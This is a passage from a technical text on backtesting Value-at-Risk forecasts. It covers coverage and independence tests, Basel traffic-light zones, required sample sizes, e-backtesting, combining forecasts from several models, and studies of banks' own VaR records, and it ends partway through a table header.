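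The test's chi-square approximation is poor when so few violations are expected. With 250 days and a correct 1 percent VaR, the test rejects the model 9.5 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, mostly because a correct model has an 8.1 percent chance of producing no violations, which leads to rejection. If the true violation rate is 2 percent, the test rejects the model only 24 percent of the time.

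In *Evaluating Interval Forecasts* (1998), Christoffersen objected that most of the literature tested only average coverage, implicitly assuming constant volatility even where that was clearly false. The paper's independence test treats the daily record of violations as a Markov chain, in which the chance of a violation may depend on whether one occurred the day before. Let u be the probability of a violation after a day without one, and v the probability after a violation. The null hypothesis is u = v. The test estimates both from the data and compares the likelihood with that of a single common rate, using a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

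The test result depends on very few days. If a bank has ten violations in 1,000 days and two of them fall on consecutive days, LR is about 3.0 and the test does not reject. With two such pairs, LR is about 9.0 and the test rejects.

The conditional coverage test combines the coverage and independence tests. Its null hypothesis is u = v = p, and its statistic is essentially the sum of their statistics. The critical value at the 5 percent level is 5.99, from a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. Because the test spreads its power over two kinds of error, it can accept a model that the coverage test alone would reject.

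Engle and Manganelli's dynamic quantile test uses more information. It subtracts p from each I_t and regresses the result on a constant, its own values on several previous days and the current VaR forecast. The null hypothesis is that all the coefficients are zero, so that neither past violations nor the forecast helps predict a violation. A tester can add other variables known the evening before, such as recent volatility. *On Quantile Regression Forests for Modelling Mixed-Frequency and Longitudinal Data* (2025) lists this test with Kupiec's and Christoffersen's as the main backtesting procedures in the VaR literature.

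### The Basel traffic light

Bank supervisors use a simpler rule. They count the violations of a bank's 1 percent VaR over the most recent 250 days. Zero to four violations put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone (originally called yellow) and ten or more in the red zone.

If the model is correct and days are independent, the count has a binomial distribution with n = 250 and p = 0.01. The probability of four violations or fewer is

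0.081 + 0.205 + 0.257 + 0.215 + 0.134 = 0.892,

so a correct model leaves the green zone 10.8 percent of the time. The same calculation with p = 0.02 gives a probability of 43.9 percent, so a model with twice the intended number of violations looks acceptable in almost half of all years. The table extends the calculation to other rates, using the probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* for whole percentages.

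| True violation rate | Green (0 to 4) | Amber (5 to 9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 1.5 percent | 67.8% | 31.7% | 0.5% |
| 2 percent | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3 percent | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4 percent | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |

Moving the boundary reduces one error but increases the other. If the amber zone began at seven violations, a correct model would fall outside the green zone 1.4 percent of the time, but a model with a true violation rate of 3 percent would stay in it 37.5 percent of the time. The Committee cites this trade-off as its reason for using three zones instead of a single pass mark. In the amber zone, a supervisor should ask the bank for more information before acting.

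In its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), the Committee acknowledged that backtests are "limited in their power" to distinguish accurate from inaccurate models. It also explained why it matters whether a model's violation rate is 3 percent or the intended 1 percent. For normally distributed results, the two quantiles are 1.88 and 2.33 standard deviations, so the correct VaR is nearly 25 percent higher than the model's. Under a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, it is 44 percent higher.

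The zone determines the multiplier on the bank's capital requirement, which is 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 at five violations, 1.92 at nine and 2.00 in the red zone. The increase is meant to bring the model back to the 1 percent standard. Five violations in 250 days suggest a true rate of 2 percent, and for a normal distribution the 1 percent VaR is 13 percent higher than the 2 percent VaR, about the same as the increase from 1.50 to 1.70. The Committee says that concern about fat tails also influenced the increases, but they stay close to the normal ratios. For a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, the multiplier would have to rise by 25 percent instead of 13 at five violations, and by 61 percent instead of 33 at ten.

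Supervisors repeat the count every quarter, which raises the chance of a false alarm. Even with only one count a year, a correct model has a 43 percent chance of leaving the green zone at least once in five years, and quarterly counts raise that chance further.

The count also depends on how the bank measures its losses. Its actual results include fees and trading during the day, while hypothetical results show what the previous evening's positions would have earned if the bank had left them unchanged. Fee income can hide a violation, and intraday trading can cause one unrelated to the model. The Committee requires banks to calculate both results and use the larger count, which makes a bad model harder to hide but also makes a correct model somewhat more likely to leave the green zone.

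### How many days a test needs

Suppose that a tester wants to distinguish a true violation rate p₁ from the target p. The test is one-sided at the 5 percent level and should have 80 percent power, which means that it rejects the wrong model four times in five. The normal approximation to the binomial distribution gives the number of days as

T = { [1.645 √(p(1 − p)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))] / (p₁ − p) }².

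For p = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.015, the two terms in the square brackets are 0.164 and 0.102. Dividing their sum by 0.005 gives 53.2, and squaring that gives about 2,800 trading days, or 11 years. For a 2.5 percent VaR with a true rate of 3.75 percent, the same formula gives about 1,100 days.

| True rate as a multiple of the target | Days at 1 percent | Days at 2.5 percent | Expected violations if the model is correct |
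|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 16,300 | 6,400 | about 160 |
| 1.5 | 2,800 | 1,100 | about 28 |
| 2 | 800 | 310 | about 8 |

The last column is nearly the same for both levels. To detect a violation rate 1.5 times too high, a tester needs a period in which a correct model would have about 28 violations. That period is 2.5 times as long for a 1 percent VaR as for a 2.5 percent VaR.

If losses exceed a 1 percent VaR 1.5 percent of the time, the VaR is 7 percent too low for normal returns and 12 percent too low for Student-t returns with 4 degrees of freedom. These errors are smaller than the sampling error in a VaR estimated from a year of data, so a sound method can fail a long backtest because of ordinary estimation error. A short backtest is unlikely to detect a poor method.

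The 2.5 percent level loses its advantage when the model gets the shape of the tail wrong. In the worked example at the start, a bank used a normal distribution for Student-t returns, and its losses exceeded its 1 percent VaR on 1.5 percent of days. A backtest at the 1 percent level would need about 11 years of data to detect this. At the 2.5 percent level, the normal and Student-t quantiles almost coincide, so a backtest would not reveal the mistake in any practical number of years.

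### Violations that cluster in turbulent periods

The sample sizes above assume independent days. Changing volatility makes checking harder because a model's VaR can be wrong every day and still be exceeded at the right average rate, like the pooled VaR in the earlier example of calm and turbulent days.

Suppose that a model responds too slowly to volatility, so that violations occur on 0.4 percent of calm days and 4 percent of turbulent ones. If one day in six is turbulent, the average is

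(5/6) × 0.4 + (1/6) × 4 = 1 percent.

The model exactly satisfies the null hypothesis of the coverage test, even though two-thirds of its violations fall on one-sixth of the days. In a full year of turbulence, the bank would expect ten violations and would almost certainly leave the green zone. But over 50 turbulent days, it would expect only two, compared with 0.5 for a correct model, and neither number would attract a supervisor's attention.

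The coverage test still has some power in this situation, because clustered violations make the total more variable. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (2017) makes this point about a wider class of unconditional tests, which can detect dependence only if it is persistent and positive. If turbulent spells in the example last 50 days on average and calm ones 250, the variance of the number of violations is about 2.5 times the binomial variance. In a long sample, the coverage test would then reject the model only about 21 percent of the time.

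Christoffersen's independence test should be better suited to the problem, but it only tests whether a violation depends on there having been one the day before. In the example, the chance of a violation on the day after another violation is 2.8 percent, compared with 1 percent for a correct model. Ten violations in 1,000 days would therefore produce 0.28 pairs of consecutive violations on average, and the test rejects only if there are at least two.

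The number of days required depends heavily on what the tester compares. The normal approximation for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power gives these rough figures for the same model:

| Comparison of violation rates | Days needed |
|---|---|
| After a day with a violation and after a day without one | 35,000 |
| After 20 days with at least one violation and after 20 days with none | 3,600 |
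| On turbulent days and on calm days | 670 |

The last comparison is the most powerful because it uses volatility, which causes the clustering, instead of inferring it from rare violations. This is the argument for including volatility in the dynamic quantile test. In practice, a tester has to estimate which days are turbulent, so the test would need more than 670 days of data.

The one-day test is also weak in simulations. Pajhede reports that Christoffersen's tests have low power on violations from simulated returns with realistic properties, and cites the same finding from earlier work by Christoffersen and Pelletier. One explanation is that the dependence extends over more than one day. Pajhede's own test therefore lets the chance of a violation depend on several previous days, as the 20-day comparison in the table does.

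The coverage test has particular difficulty detecting flaws in historical simulation. Large losses raise later forecasts, so a period with few violations tends to follow one with many. Over several years, the share of violations stays close to p even if the forecast tracks volatility poorly. The number of violations can vary less than it would for a correct model, and the test then rejects less often than its nominal 5 percent. A bank that judges historical simulation by its average number of violations will therefore usually conclude that it works.

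### Testing several levels at once

A tester can get more information from each day by examining several VaR levels together. For each day, the bank records the probability that its model gave, the evening before, to a return at least as bad as the one that occurred. A probability below 0.01 is a violation of the 1 percent VaR. If the model is right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The tests in *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* weight parts of this range differently and include several earlier tests as special cases.

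The table shows what such a test can add when the bank assumes normal returns but they actually follow a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and the same variance. It gives the share of days in each part of the loss tail.

| Size of loss | Share the normal model implies | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond the 1 percent VaR | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Between the 2.5 and 1 percent VaR | 1.5% | 1.0% |
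| Between the 5 and 2.5 percent VaR | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Smaller losses and all gains | 95.0% | 96.0% |

At the 2.5 percent level, the errors in the first two rows cancel, so a backtest at that level alone cannot detect them. A test that compares all four shares uses both the shortage of moderate losses and the excess of large ones. By the chi-square approximation, it needs about 1,300 days for 80 percent power, compared with about 3,000 for a two-sided test of the 1 percent violations alone.

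That is still more than five years of data. The approximation is also unreliable in short samples, because the outermost group contains only two or three days a year. The bank also has to store its forecast of the whole tail instead of a single number. When volatility changes, a test of the average shares has the same weakness as the coverage test, because too many large losses in turbulent periods can offset too few in calm ones.

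### Pooling many assets

Testing the same method on many assets also yields more violations. A hundred stocks over 500 days provide 50,000 forecasts, and a correct 1 percent VaR should produce about 500 violations.

A simple pooled test compares the total number of violations with its expected value, but errors in opposite directions can cancel. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *High Dimensional Mean Test for Shrinking Random Variables with Applications to Backtesting*, simulated 100 assets over 500 days, with a true violation rate of 2.5 percent for 20 assets, 0.5 percent for 60 and 1 percent for 20. These rates average exactly 1 percent, so the pooled test had little power even though the forecasts were wrong for 80 assets. Testing each asset separately also failed, because five expected violations per asset are too few for the usual approximations.

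Chen and Zhou's solution is to pool overlapping groups of assets. They arrange the assets in a circle and, starting at each asset, form a group of q neighbouring assets. They then compute a test statistic for each group and take the one with the largest absolute value. To find the critical value, they use a bootstrap that multiplies each day's data by a random number, which preserves the dependence between overlapping groups.

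The method works only if the group size q and the number of assets have no common factor. Suppose the average error is zero in every group. Neighbouring groups differ by one asset at each end, so those two assets, which are q places apart, must have the same error. If there is no common factor, moving around the circle in steps of q reaches every asset, so all the errors must be equal. Since they average zero, each must be zero. Larger groups contain more violations and make the test's false-alarm rate more accurate, but they also allow more errors to cancel.

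Chen and Zhou applied the test to 92 stocks in the S&P 100 index over 502 days in 2023 and 2024. They estimated a GARCH model for each stock from the previous 3,000 days and combined it with one of three estimates of the 1 percent innovation quantile: the sample quantile, a fitted skewed Student-t and extreme value theory. All three methods passed, with p-values of 0.75, 0.70 and 0.91. A correct model would produce about 460 violations, far more than any single portfolio could provide in two years, so the result is fairly strong evidence that the average rate was right for groups of stocks. Chen and Zhou had to compare forecast scores separately to rank the three methods.

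Because stocks fall together, 460 pooled violations contain less information than 460 independent events. The theory requires dependence between stocks to be weak except within small clusters. Chen and Zhou found that extreme losses in their sample roughly fit this pattern, but losses in a market-wide crash might not. The test also assumes that violations are independent from one day to the next and compares average rates over the whole period, so it could accept a method that has too many violations in every turbulent spell. The two years tested fall between the market stresses of 2022 and early 2025. The test evaluates a forecasting method across stocks, while a bank needs to know whether the VaR of its own portfolio is right.

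### Monitoring forecasts day by day

The usual tests assume that the tester chooses the number of days in advance. A risk manager who checks the result every day and stops at the first rejection will eventually reject a correct model. Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2026) designed e-backtesting to avoid this problem. In *On E-Backtesting*, Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026) explain the method and calculate how much data it needs.

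The method checks expected shortfall (ES) together with VaR. For each day it computes an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecasts are adequate:

e_t = max(L_t − VaR_t, 0) / [p (ES_t − VaR_t)],

where L_t is the loss on day t. On a day without a violation, e_t is zero. On a violation, the loss exceeds VaR by ES − VaR on average, so the average e-value is 1/p, or 100 at the 1 percent level. Since violations have probability p, the overall average is 1. If the bank understates ES, the average is higher.

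The tester then treats these numbers as the payoffs of a bet against the bank's forecasts. Starting with a capital of 1, the tester stakes a fraction λ_t each day, which gives

M_t = M_{t−1} (1 − λ_t + λ_t e_t).

With a stake of 1 percent, each day without a violation reduces the tester's capital by 1 percent, and a violation of average size almost doubles it. Two such violations in quick succession raise the capital from 1 to almost 4, while 69 days without a violation cancel the gain from one. If the forecasts are adequate, the tester has no expected gain from the bet, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The tester can therefore check the capital every day and reject the forecasts as soon as it reaches 20.

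That guarantee holds for every possible distribution of losses, so the threshold of 20 is very cautious in practice. Oestmann and Dickhaus simulated correct forecasts for 1,000 days with normal losses, and the capital reached 20 in only 0.16 percent of runs. A lower threshold of 3.5, meant to give false alarms in about 5 percent of runs, gave them in 3.7 percent. The lower threshold detects errors sooner but has no general guarantee.

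The next table shows how many days e-backtesting needed to detect each error in 80 percent of simulations at the threshold of 3.5. The simulations stopped at 6,000 days, or 24 years.

| Losses and forecasts | 5 percent level | 1 percent level |
|---|---|---|
| Normal losses, VaR and ES 20 percent too low | 197 | 384 |
| Normal losses, VaR and ES 10 percent too low | 974 | 1,708 |
| Student-t losses (5 degrees of freedom), VaR and ES 20 percent too low | 491 | 1,371 |
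| Student-t losses (5 degrees of freedom), VaR and ES 10 percent too low | 2,446 | over 6,000 |
| Student-t losses (5 degrees of freedom), normal model with the right variance | 3,058 | 1,218 |
| GARCH losses with normal innovations, constant forecast | 1,684 | 1,841 |
| GARCH losses with Student-t innovations, constant forecast | 5,397 | over 6,000 |
| GARCH losses with skewed Student-t innovations, constant forecast | over 6,000 | over 6,000 |

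Daily monitoring requires more data. When normal forecasts are 10 percent too low, e-backtesting needs 1,708 days at the 1 percent level, compared with about 1,150 for a one-sided coverage test with a fixed length. Fat tails increase the number of days needed, because occasional huge losses make it harder to tell whether ES is too low or the period was unlucky. Less extreme levels are generally easier to check, except that wrongly assuming a normal distribution takes more than twice as long to detect at 5 percent as at 1 percent.

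Beyond the 1 percent level, 24 years of data, or about 6,000 trading days, are often too few to check a forecast. At the 0.1 percent level, only six violations are expected in that time. In simulations with a tail index of 5 and forecasts of VaR and ES that were both 30 percent too low, e-backtesting with a threshold of 3.5 had less than 70 percent power after 6,000 days. When the VaR forecasts were correct, its power stayed below 80 percent even against forecasts that put the gap between ES and VaR at a tenth of its true size.

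The last three rows of the table show the effect of changing volatility. The constant forecasts use the long-run mean and variance of the GARCH process, so they are too low in turbulent periods and too high in calm ones. The standard betting rule sets the stake from the entire history, and it loses its gains from turbulent periods when the market calms down. Oestmann and Dickhaus also tried setting the stake from only the last 50 days. In a simulation with a constant forecast and volatility that rose and fell in a regular cycle, this raised the detection rate within 1,000 days from 36 to 65 percent. The shorter history performed slightly worse when the forecasts were too low by a constant amount, so a tester has to guess in advance which kind of error is more likely.

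Oestmann and Dickhaus prove that for any number of days, and however far the bank understates expected shortfall (ES), there is a loss distribution for which the method will almost certainly not reject the bank's forecast. This is because the missing risk can lie entirely in a loss so rare that it probably will not occur during the test.

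## How far models disagree, and what combining them achieves

Two reputable models can give very different VaR forecasts for the same portfolio on the same day. A backtest takes years to distinguish a good model from a poor one, so a wide gap between forecasts may be the only quick sign that at least one is badly wrong. A bank that can't tell which model to trust can combine several forecasts into one.

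### The ratio of the highest to the lowest forecast

In *Model Risk of Risk Models*, Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014) measured disagreement by forecasting an asset's 1 percent VaR each day with six common models and dividing the highest forecast by the lowest. Each model used the previous 1,000 days of data. The six were historical simulation, a normal distribution with the window's plain standard deviation (a moving average), exponentially weighted variance, GARCH with normal innovations, GARCH with Student-t innovations, and an extreme value model fitted to raw returns.

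For the S&P 500 between 1974 and 2012, the ratio of the highest forecast to the lowest averaged 1.76. Across 439 large US financial firms, it averaged 2.26. The table shows the highest ratio reached in several episodes.

| Episode | S&P 500 | JP Morgan shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 crash | 9.52 | 10.38 |
| 1990–91 recession | 2.06 | 3.82 |
| 1998 Russian and hedge fund crisis | 4.73 | 3.33 |
| 2001 recession | 2.02 | 2.31 |
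| 2007–09 recession and financial crisis | 6.74 | 6.90 |
| Average, 1974 to 2012 | 1.76 | 1.88 |

A maximum depends on one day, so Danielsson and colleagues also compared the mean ratio in each episode with the mean over the preceding 12 months, using 1,000 portfolios with random weights from the 100 largest financial firms. The ratio was significantly higher in the crises of 1987, 1998 and 2008, but it did not rise in the 1990 recession.

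They then removed the models one at a time and concluded that no single model drove the results. Their figures support this for 1987, when the maximum ratio for the S&P 500 stays above 8.8 whichever model they drop. Without Student-t GARCH, however, the 1998 maximum falls from 4.73 to 2.96 and the 2008 maximum from 6.74 to 4.44, though a ratio above 4 is still a serious disagreement. For some individual shares, this model could not be estimated or produced degrees of freedom barely above 2, which inflates VaR. The most extreme ratios, up to 71 for one firm, may therefore be due in large part to forecasts that a risk manager would have rejected.

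The choice of risk measure affects how far models disagree less than data preparation does. With expected shortfall at the 2.5 percent level, the average ratio for the S&P 500 was 1.84, close to the VaR figure. With overlapping ten-day returns it was 2.63, probably because the models react differently to the repeated extreme days.

### How fast each model reacts

Models disagree in a crisis mostly because they respond to new data at different speeds. Suppose volatility has been 1 percent for four years and jumps to 3 percent. If the innovations follow a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, the correct 1 percent VaR rises overnight from 2.65 to 7.95 percent. The table gives the forecasts of five models, in percent, when each day's squared return equals its average value. The GARCH models use the earlier coefficients, a = 0.10 and b = 0.88.

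| Days at the new volatility | Moving average | Historical simulation | Exponential weights | GARCH, normal | GARCH, Student-t | Highest / lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.65 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.37 | 2.70 | 4.11 | 4.74 | 5.40 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 2.51 | 2.87 | 6.01 | 6.22 | 7.08 | 2.8 |
| 60 | 2.83 | 3.34 | 6.90 | 6.44 | 7.33 | 2.6 |
| 250 | 4.03 | 5.10 | 6.98 | 6.44 | 7.34 | 1.8 |

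Before the jump, the models differ only in the shape of the tail. Twenty days after the jump, the turbulent returns make up only 2 percent of the 1,000-day window, so the moving average and historical simulation have barely changed. GARCH has made over 90 percent of its adjustment by then, but it never quite reaches the right level because its equation keeps pulling variance back towards the old long-run value.

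A single crash drives the models apart even faster. After a one-day fall of 20 percent, roughly what the S&P 500 lost in October 1987, Student-t GARCH would forecast a VaR of 16.9 percent, about six times the moving average's 2.8 percent.

The order of the forecasts reverses when volatility falls. If volatility drops back to 1 percent after the 250 turbulent days, the normal GARCH forecast returns to 2.33 percent within 60 days. Historical simulation still forecasts 5.10 percent, 2.2 times as much, because all the turbulent days remain in its window. The same model can therefore give the highest forecast in one year and the lowest in another.

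### The best model depends on the state of the market

*Old-fashioned parametric models are still the best* compares 1 and 2.5 percent VaR forecasts for six indices from emerging and developed countries, in four scenarios that differ in how volatile the market was during estimation and during testing. Its results suggest that a bank would find it hard to pick the model that suits current conditions. GARCH(1,1) with a Student-t distribution was the model least affected by changes in volatility. CAViaR with a GARCH-type recursion and filtered historical simulation with a skewed normal distribution both did very well when the test period was calm, but worse when it was turbulent.

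The bank has to choose its model before it knows which scenario will follow, so the results support using either a model that is rarely very wrong or a combination of models.

### Ways to combine forecasts

The simplest combination is the average of all the forecasts. The median is similar but ignores outliers. Araújo Santos, Jiménez-Martin and colleagues (2011) present evidence that the median of several models' VaR forecasts is robust to a financial crisis.

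A bank can also weight the forecasts by their past accuracy. With two models, the combined forecast is

VaR = w₀ + w₁VaR₁ + (1 − w₁)VaR₂,

where the constant w₀ corrects any bias that the models share. Quantile regression chooses w₀ and w₁ to minimise the quantile score, the same criterion that Engle and Manganelli use to fit CAViaR. Fuertes and Olmo (2013) point out that individual forecasts can be biased and still combine, by this method, into one with correct conditional coverage. That property holds for the data used to choose the weights, and a bank needs it to hold tomorrow.

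Taylor (2020), in *Forecast Combinations for Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall*, uses scores that judge VaR and ES together. The "minimum score" method finds the weights that give the lowest past score, with one set for VaR and another for the gap between VaR and ES. All weights are non-negative and each set adds up to 1, so the combined ES can never be smaller than the combined VaR. The "relative score" method uses a formula instead, with the weight of model m proportional to

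exp(−λS_m),

where S_m is the model's total past score and a lower score is better. If λ is zero, all models get the same weight. If λ is very large, the model with the best record gets all of it. The bank has to estimate only λ, however many models it combines.

Switching lets the combination change with volatility. Taylor and Wang (2025), in *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, blend the simple average with the relative-score combination. The weight on the simple average is

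1/(1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁z_t))),

where z_t is the average VaR forecast across all models, which rises and falls with volatility. For the FTSE 100, the estimated weight on the simple average tended to be lower in volatile periods, so past accuracy counted for more when the market was turbulent.

A bank can also use the most or least cautious of several forecasts. The six-index comparison recommends the "minimum" of the forecasts from a Student-t GARCH model and either an extreme value or a CAViaR model. If VaR is written as a negative return, as is common in this literature, the minimum is the more cautious forecast.

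### Why averaging can help, and how it can fail

Bayer (2017) lists three standard arguments for combining forecasts: models with different assumptions or data diversify each other's errors, combinations tend to withstand structural breaks, and averaging reduces the effect of any one model's mistakes. Diversification helps less when the errors are more correlated. If two unbiased forecasts each have a typical error of 20 percent and the errors are uncorrelated, their average has a typical error of 14 percent. With a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for two GARCH models fitted to the same returns, it is 19.5 percent. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the models share, such as a tail that is too thin.

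Averaging can also spoil coverage. Take the earlier market in which one day in ten is turbulent, and suppose that one model always forecasts the pooled VaR while another knows each day's volatility. Both have correct coverage on average, but combinations of the two do not:

| Forecast | Calm days | Turbulent days | Violation rate over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 3.85 | 3.85 | 1.0% |
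| Model that knows volatility | 2.33 | 6.98 | 1.0% |
| Average of the two | 3.09 | 5.42 | 0.4% |
| More cautious of the two | 3.85 | 6.98 | 0.1% |
| Less cautious of the two | 2.33 | 3.85 | 1.9% |

The average of the two forecasts is too high on calm days and too low on turbulent ones, when losses exceed it 3.6 percent of the time. Using the higher of the two forecasts can only err by having too few violations when both models have correct coverage, because a loss must exceed both forecasts to count as a violation. This approach does very well in a backtest that penalises violations, as long as the bank ignores the cost of the extra capital. It makes more sense when a bank suspects that each model is sometimes far too low.

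Weights could correct these coverage errors, but the bank has to estimate them from the same few tail events used to estimate the models. In Taylor and Wang's largest experiment, the minimum score method has 178 free weights to estimate from an 1,800-day window, in which a correct 2.5 percent VaR would have about 45 violations.

### Combinations in the financial crisis

Chiriac and Pohlmeier (2010, *How Risky is the Value at Risk?*) tested pairs of forecasts on three portfolios of 30 US stocks with small, medium and large market values. Single models, estimated on samples that began between 1987 and 2005, had mixed records at the 1 percent level. Between September 2008 and July 2009, losses exceeded the VaR from GARCH with normal innovations on 3.2 to 4.6 percent of days, depending on the portfolio and the sample.

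They chose the combination weights in two ways. One was quantile regression, and the other looked for weights that gave violations on 1 percent of days, with no link between successive violations. When they chose the weights and counted the violations on the same days, quantile regression gave rates close to 1 percent almost everywhere, which follows from how the method works.

In a fairer test starting in July 2008, the researchers re-estimated the weights each day from all the data since the crisis began a year earlier, then forecast the next day. Over 250 days, including the collapse of Lehman Brothers, the combinations had between zero and seven violations, most often three, against an expected 2.5. Pairs of mediocre models therefore made acceptable ones, even though their weights moved erratically between mid-September and December 2008. This is weaker evidence than the number of combinations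 suggests, because all of them were tested on the same 250 days, and a model can pass a backtest of that length with anything from one to six violations.

One type of single model, GARCH with an extreme value tail, did about as well. Estimated on data going back to 1987, it had violation rates of 0 to 1.4 percent in the ten months from September 2008. Estimated on data from 2005 onwards, it had a rate of 3.2 percent for the small-company portfolio. A combination may spare a bank the choice of sample, though in July 2007 a bank had no crisis data from which to estimate the weights. *Improving the value at risk forecasts* (Chiriac and Pohlmeier, 2012), the journal version of the work, again reports that combinations outperform standard models overall.

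### Longer tests on stock indices

Taylor combined up to five methods on the CAC 40, DAX 30, FTSE 100, Nikkei 225 and S&P 500. Each index had 6,000 days of returns ending in May 2017. Taylor fitted the models on the first 2,000 days, estimated the weights on the next 2,000 and compared forecasts on the last 2,000, rolling both estimation windows forward daily. The table shows each method's percentage improvement in quantile score over a 250-day historical simulation, averaged over the indices.

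| Method | 1 percent VaR | 5 percent VaR |
|---|---|---|
| GJR-GARCH with Student-t | 20.0 | 11.1 |
| Volatility model using daily high-low ranges | 20.8 | 10.5 |
| Asymmetric expectile model | 20.9 | 11.6 |
| Asymmetric CAViaR with extreme value tail | 20.1 | 11.6 |
| Simple average of these four | 22.2 | 12.1 |
| Relative score | 22.1 | 11.9 |
| Minimum score | 22.4 | 12.0 |

Every combination beat every single model, but by a small margin. At the 1 percent level, the best combination scored about 2 percent lower than the best single model. The simple average scored within a fraction of a point of the weighted methods at 1 percent and slightly better than them at 5 percent. When Taylor added historical simulation to the pool, all three combinations did worse at the 1 percent level, the simple average most of all.

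Taylor also computed model confidence sets, which keep every method that is statistically indistinguishable from the best one. The combinations were in nearly all the sets, but so were the good single models. At the 1 percent level, the range-based model was in the set for all five indices under every score. The CAViaR model with an extreme value tail passed every coverage and ES test at both levels. Even with eight years of forecasts, a bank already running one well-specified model could therefore not have shown that a combination was better.

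Taylor and Wang ran a much larger comparison, testing 90 methods and 19 ways of combining them for 2.5 percent forecasts on six indices. They evaluated the forecasts over 1,800 days ending in May 2022, which included the pandemic crash. Their pool of six methods, chosen for variety, contained historical simulation, exponentially weighted variance, two GARCH-type models, a CAViaR model and an expectile model. The table again gives the percentage improvement over a 250-day historical simulation, here averaged over five scores. The last column shows the results when the windows for both the models and the weights are halved to 900 days.

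| Combination | 90 methods | 6 methods | 6 methods, 900-day windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method with the best recent score | 13.5 | 14.5 | 17.1 |
| Simple average | 14.1 | 13.6 | 15.2 |
| Average without the least cautious forecasts | 14.3 | 14.1 | 15.3 |
| Relative score | 14.4 | 14.7 | 17.4 |
| Minimum score | 14.5 | 14.9 | 17.3 |
| Switching with volatility | 14.3 | 14.5 | 17.4 |

With 90 methods, every combination beat using whichever method had scored best recently. Weighted combinations did better with six varied methods than with 90, probably because many of the 90 were near-copies that added weights to estimate without adding information. Simple averages were less accurate with the six, two of which were weak.

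Trimming the least cautious forecasts improved on the simple average of 90 methods, and Taylor and Wang conclude that the pool tended to understate risk. With windows shortened to 900 days, trimming had almost no advantage, scoring 15.1 compared with 15.0 for the simple average. The understatement may therefore come partly from long windows that reacted slowly, as in the worked example above. Shortening the windows also raised the scores of the weighted combinations by more than two points, more than the gap between the best and worst ways of combining six methods with long windows.

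Switching gained nothing over the relative score method, which it includes as a component. The state of volatility affects which model is best, but a rule that reacts to volatility has two more parameters and few turbulent periods from which to estimate them. With six methods and short windows, using the method that had recently performed best came within 0.3 points of the best combination.

### Choosing models before combining them

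A poor model can make a combined forecast worse, so a bank might discard the weak models first. Amendola, Candila and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall forecasts via the Model Confidence Set*, repeat this selection every day. From 32 models, they combine only those in the model confidence set for the previous 1,000 days. One version gives more weight to recent days, so that the last 100 count for nearly all of the score, and it keeps fewer models.

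One study tested combined forecasts on nine stock indices with data from 2013 to mid-2022, and counted the indices for which a forecast passed all six backtests and belonged to the final confidence set. Combining the recently successful models with relative-score weights achieved this for seven indices at the 2.5 percent level and six at the 1 percent level. The simple average and the median of all 32 models did so for at most three. No single model passed consistently, although CAViaR models with intraday volatility data were strong competitors at the 1 percent level. Their ranking depended on how intraday volatility was measured, so a bank using them would also have to choose the right measure.

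Even a correct forecast may do no better than seven out of nine, because six independent tests at the 5 percent level would together reject it about a quarter of the time. The evaluation also covers fewer than 900 days per index, with about nine violations expected at the 1 percent level, so a difference of one or two indices between methods means little.

### Reporting the spread

Danielsson and colleagues object to any averaging of forecasts from different models. Some users of VaR want a stable figure, others want one that adjusts quickly or captures fat tails, and an average gives none of them what they need. They would rather have banks choose a model that suits their purpose and publish a confidence interval with each forecast.

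An interval from one model reflects errors in its estimated coefficients, but it does not show whether another model would give twice the figure. Reporting the highest and lowest forecasts beside the main one shows how far the models disagree. On day 20 of the example above, a bank that relies on historical simulation would report a VaR of 2.9 percent. If it also reported a range of 2.5 to 7.1 percent, its managers would know that the figure depended heavily on how much weight the model gave to the past month. They could then cut positions, or base limits on the highest forecast until the models agreed again.

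The range has to come from models that the bank would be willing to use, since one badly estimated model can widen it. Even a narrow range gives little reassurance that the forecasts are right. Just before the jump in the example, the five forecasts lay between 2.3 and 2.7 percent, but the next day's correct VaR was 7.95 percent. Danielsson and colleagues found that the VIX, an index of expected volatility derived from option prices, helped to predict the ratio between forecasts for the S&P 500, but the ratio did not help to predict the VIX. A risk manager can therefore use the range to judge how much to trust today's figure, but it is of little use for predicting the next crisis.

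## The record of banks' own Value-at-Risk forecasts

Most of the comparisons so far use stock indices or fixed portfolios. A bank's trading book is harder to forecast because its positions change every day and their value can depend on several thousand market prices. Under the capital rules that took effect in 1998, large banks keep a daily record of their 1 percent VaR and the trading result that followed. Studies of these records find that the forecasts were too high in calm years, so violations were too rare, and too low during crises, when violations came in clusters.

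### Six US banks and a simple benchmark

In *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (2001, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2002), Berkowitz and O'Brien studied the daily records of six large US banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. To protect the banks' identities, they divided each bank's figures by the standard deviation of its daily trading result.

Berkowitz and O'Brien compared the banks' forecasts with those of a GARCH(1,1) model with normal innovations, fitted to each bank's total daily profit or loss. The model used no information about the bank's positions or the markets it traded in. They re-estimated it every day. Its forecasts for the first 165 days were based on the same data used to fit it, but the results for the remaining days were very similar.

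| Bank | Days | Expected violations | Violations, bank's model | Violations, GARCH | Average VaR, bank's model | Average VaR, GARCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
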